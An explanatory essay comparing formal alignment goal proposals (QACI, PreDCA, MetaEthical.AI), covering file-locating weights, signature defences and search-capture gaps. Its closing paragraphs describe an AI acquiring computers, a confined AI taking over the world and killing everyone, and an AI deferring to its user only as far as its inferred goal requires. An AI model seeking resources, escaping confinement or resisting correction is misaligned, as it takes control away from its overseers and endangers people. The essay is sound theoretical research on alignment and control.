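Tamsin Leake, of the alignment group Orthogonal, was inspired by PreDCA but doubted that its mathematics would pick out the part of a person's mind whose wishes matter. Her alternative lets the person answer in words. A computer sends the nurse a large file of random bits, the "question". She thinks about it for a day and sends back another file, the "answer". The AI starts to work only after that. Its goal depends on what she would have answered if the file had contained a different question, such as a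 request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions. Leake calls the period between the two files a "question-answer counterfactual interval", or QACI.

A day is too short to work out what humanity should want, but her answer on one hypothetical day can become the question for the next, until she answers that the work is finished.

*Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* argues that a file with a causal connection to a human is an easier target than a diamond, because nobody has to define a diamond in terms of physics. The drawback is that the human gains the power to decide.

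The AI has to find the file in the world before it can vary it. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, define a weight for each possible location of a file *b* that is *n* bits long. With their notation simplified, the weight of a location γ is

*w*(γ) = Σ P(*f*, *g* | ξ) × δ(ω) × 2^(−*n*) × *S*(ω, *g*(*b*′, τ)) / (*R*_f + *R*_g).

The symbols have these meanings:

- ω is a complete state of the world at one time.
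- *f* is a program that splits ω into the file *b* and τ, which is everything else.
- *g* is a program that puts τ back together with any other file *b*′ of the same length, which gives an altered world. Applying *f* to the altered world must give back *b*′ and τ.
- γ is the location, which the definition represents as the rule that turns each possible file into the corresponding altered world.
- P(*f*, *g* | ξ) is higher for simpler programs. ξ is information that several searches can share, such as how to read a certain laptop's memory.
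- δ(ω) is the weight of that state among the times being searched. For each *f* and *g*, only the states with the highest weight count.
- *S* measures how much of their past the real and altered worlds have in common.
- *R*_f and *R*_g are the running times of the two programs.

The sum Σ covers every combination of *f*, *g*, ω and *b*′ that fits the location γ. The factor 2^(−*n*) gives each replacement file equal weight.

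The full definition begins with every possible starting state of a universe. The AI receives two very large collections of data to help it find the right state, which Leake and Persson suggest could include its own code and a copy of Wikipedia. One collection exists before the question and the other appears after it, and the definition requires the question's world-state to come before the second collection's. The AI then replaces the question, looks for an answer in the altered future and evaluates its text as mathematics, which gives a score for each action.

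The search therefore returns a text, never a person. If the nurse's computer stores copies of the question on its disk, in its memory and in a backup, each copy is a possible location. Replacing the file before she opens it changes what she reads, but if only the backup is replaced, she still reads and answers the original question.

The definition has two defences. First, it gives more weight to simpler programs. In the version that Leake and Persson sketch, each extra bit divides the weight by four, so a copy that takes ten more bits to locate counts about a million times less. Second, each answer must carry a signature, a string of about two billion bits computed from the answer and the question together, so an answer to the old question would have the wrong signature. Producing the signature must take too much computation for the AI or either of the two search programs, so that none of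 them can forge an answer.

These defences leave a gap. For each location of the question, the definition rescales the weights of the possible results to add up to one, so that an answer doesn't count for less because it is hard to find. But the prior gives every program some weight, including very long programs that can "find" a correctly signed answer in unrelated data because the signature is written into them. For the backup copy, where no real answer exists, rescaling would turn these tiny weights into a full vote. That vote still counts only in proportion to the weight of the backup's location, so the damage depends on how easy the backup is to find.

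Leake and Persson also worried about someone planting a copy of the question to capture the search. The rule about δ is meant to prevent this by choosing the closest matching time. But it compares only the states that one pair of programs can read, so it doesn't rule out a copy in another place, which needs a different pair.

### Reading values from a brain

June Ku's specification, MetaEthical.AI, starts with the brain. Ku assumes that the AI has unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the brains of the adults in it. For each brain, the AI looks for a decision algorithm that matches the brain's causal structure, summarizes the person's behaviour briefly and makes the person look as reasonable as possible. The AI takes the person's beliefs, preferences and standards for revising those preferences from this algorithm. It then works out what the standards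 imply and acts on the result.

This specification is less likely than the others to return a keyboard or a file, because neither has the structure of a decision algorithm. But Ku supplies the brains at the start, which avoids the search for people. A real robot would have to find the brains in its learned model, and a detailed recording or computer model of a brain might match the same algorithm.

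The question of what a concept refers to also arises inside the brain. Ku's account of meaning starts with sense data, which refer to their own occurrence, and builds other concepts by combining sense data logically and causally. The nurse's concept of Ana would then be something like "whatever causes these experiences in this way". Light and retinal images also cause those experiences, so the concept's causal structure has to rule them out.

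Another reader preferred Christiano's definition because it leaves questions about the nature of ethics to the person who deliberates, while Ku's builds in an answer. This reader also doubted that people's basic standards determine their moral views, since their surroundings and competition for status strongly influence those views.

### Which cause counts

All data have many causes, and each proposal needs a rule that stops the search at the right one. The rules accept different things:

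| Part of the history | Precursor test (Kosoy) | Causal loop (Kosoy) | Answer to the file (Leake) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| Her mother | accepted | rejected | matters only through the nurse |
| The electrician who wired the server room | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Her keyboard | not an agent | not an agent | its errors count as her words |
| Software that finishes her sentences | probably rejected | possibly accepted | its words count as hers |
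| Evolution | depends on what counts as an agent | rejected | matters only through the nurse |

The writing software is the most worrying entry because it is the most ordinary, since many people now let a language model draft what they write. A robot that looked for the source of the nurse's answer would find a mixture of her and the software, and the text alone might not show which parts she had decided. The designers could remove the software from her computer, but they would have to think of every such influence before the question was sent.

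A preference for simple explanations settles much of what the causal link leaves open, and it is less objective than it looks. Simplicity is measured by program length, which depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes all lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount could easily exceed the ten bits that separate two copies of a file. Kosoy raises a related concern that the AI's prior may differ from the user's. She hopes the difference will be small and expects it to matter mainly where a mistake can't be undone.

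### People who come later

Once the AI is running, it can influence the people it is supposed to serve. Kosoy's PreDCA and Leake's QACI avoid giving it an incentive to do so by relying only on the past. PreDCA uses the user's values from before the AI began to affect her, and QACI uses an interval that ended before the AI did anything. Hibbard similarly proposed judging outcomes by the values people held earlier.

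The drawback is that neither goal improves when the nurse changes her mind for good reasons. Kosoy acknowledges that once her AI is confident it has found the right user, it will defer to that person only as far as the inferred utility function requires. She is pessimistic about the alternative, designing an AI to accept correction, because she considers "corrigibility" an unnatural concept and therefore hard to formalize. Yudkowsky's 2001 AI, by contrast, keeps taking its programmers' statements into account, so they can correct it, but their later statements have to remain trustworthy.

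Suppose Ana arrives at the hospital a year after the robot starts work. She isn't in its causal history, so she matters only because the nurse cared about future patients. That may be enough, since people care about strangers and children not yet born, and a utility function inferred from the nurse could include them. But the robot must then apply the nurse's concept of a patient to someone the nurse had never met. A lifelike doll in the bed raises the same question as before, but the robot must now work out whether the nurse, on reflection, would have counted the doll as a patient.

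It also matters whose values the AI finds. Kosoy describes her method for a single user and leaves the extension to groups as an exercise. In a discussion of *All we need is a pointer*, one participant was 60% confident that almost everyone, including Mao Zedong, would arrive at nearly the same values if they were rational enough. The participant admitted that if this was wrong, the choice of person would be a huge problem. A 40% chance of such a problem is a good reason to base the AI's goal on more than one person, which Kosoy's method can't yet do.

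### A calculation that nobody can carry out

None of these definitions can be computed as written, because they refer to every possible program, to whole universes from their first moment, or to perfect models of brains. *The formal goal is a pointer* argues that this objection misunderstands the purpose. It says the designers don't need to know human values, only to point at them firmly, and an advanced AI will learn what those values are as it learns about the world. It also mentions the objection that anyone able to do the calculation could upload some humans instead.

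Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* gives a fuller answer through characters from an animated series. One of them asks whether another, Shinji, is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. An exact answer would require computing the history of the universe up to Shinji, but anyone who knows him can make a good guess. An AI could guess too, and could ask people for help. Kosoy similarly distinguishes specifying a function from finding an algorithm that approximates it, but says the details of such an algorithm are still unknown.

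That is a fair reply to the charge that an uncomputable goal is meaningless, but it is less convincing as a reason for confidence. People learn to guess well about Shinji because he sometimes tells them what he was thinking. Nobody will observe what the nurse would have written after a thousand hypothetical days, so the AI can test its method only on shorter and easier questions. An AI that compares many actions will also tend to choose one whose score it has overestimated, much as the robot that searched a million scenes chose a decoy.

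In QACI, the correct scores are fixed by mathematics, so the AI can't change them by tampering with the nurse or her files. But the scores are hard to calculate, and more computers would improve the AI's estimates, which gives it a motive to acquire them. In the dialogue, Leake accepts that an AI which could act freely would take over the world and kill everyone to get more computers. The plan therefore confines the AI so that its only influence is a single output, such as one command for a computer to run. Leake expects that command to build a second AI that would act in the world without the same confinement, so the first AI's estimate of the nurse's answer has to be good enough to guide the second AI's design.
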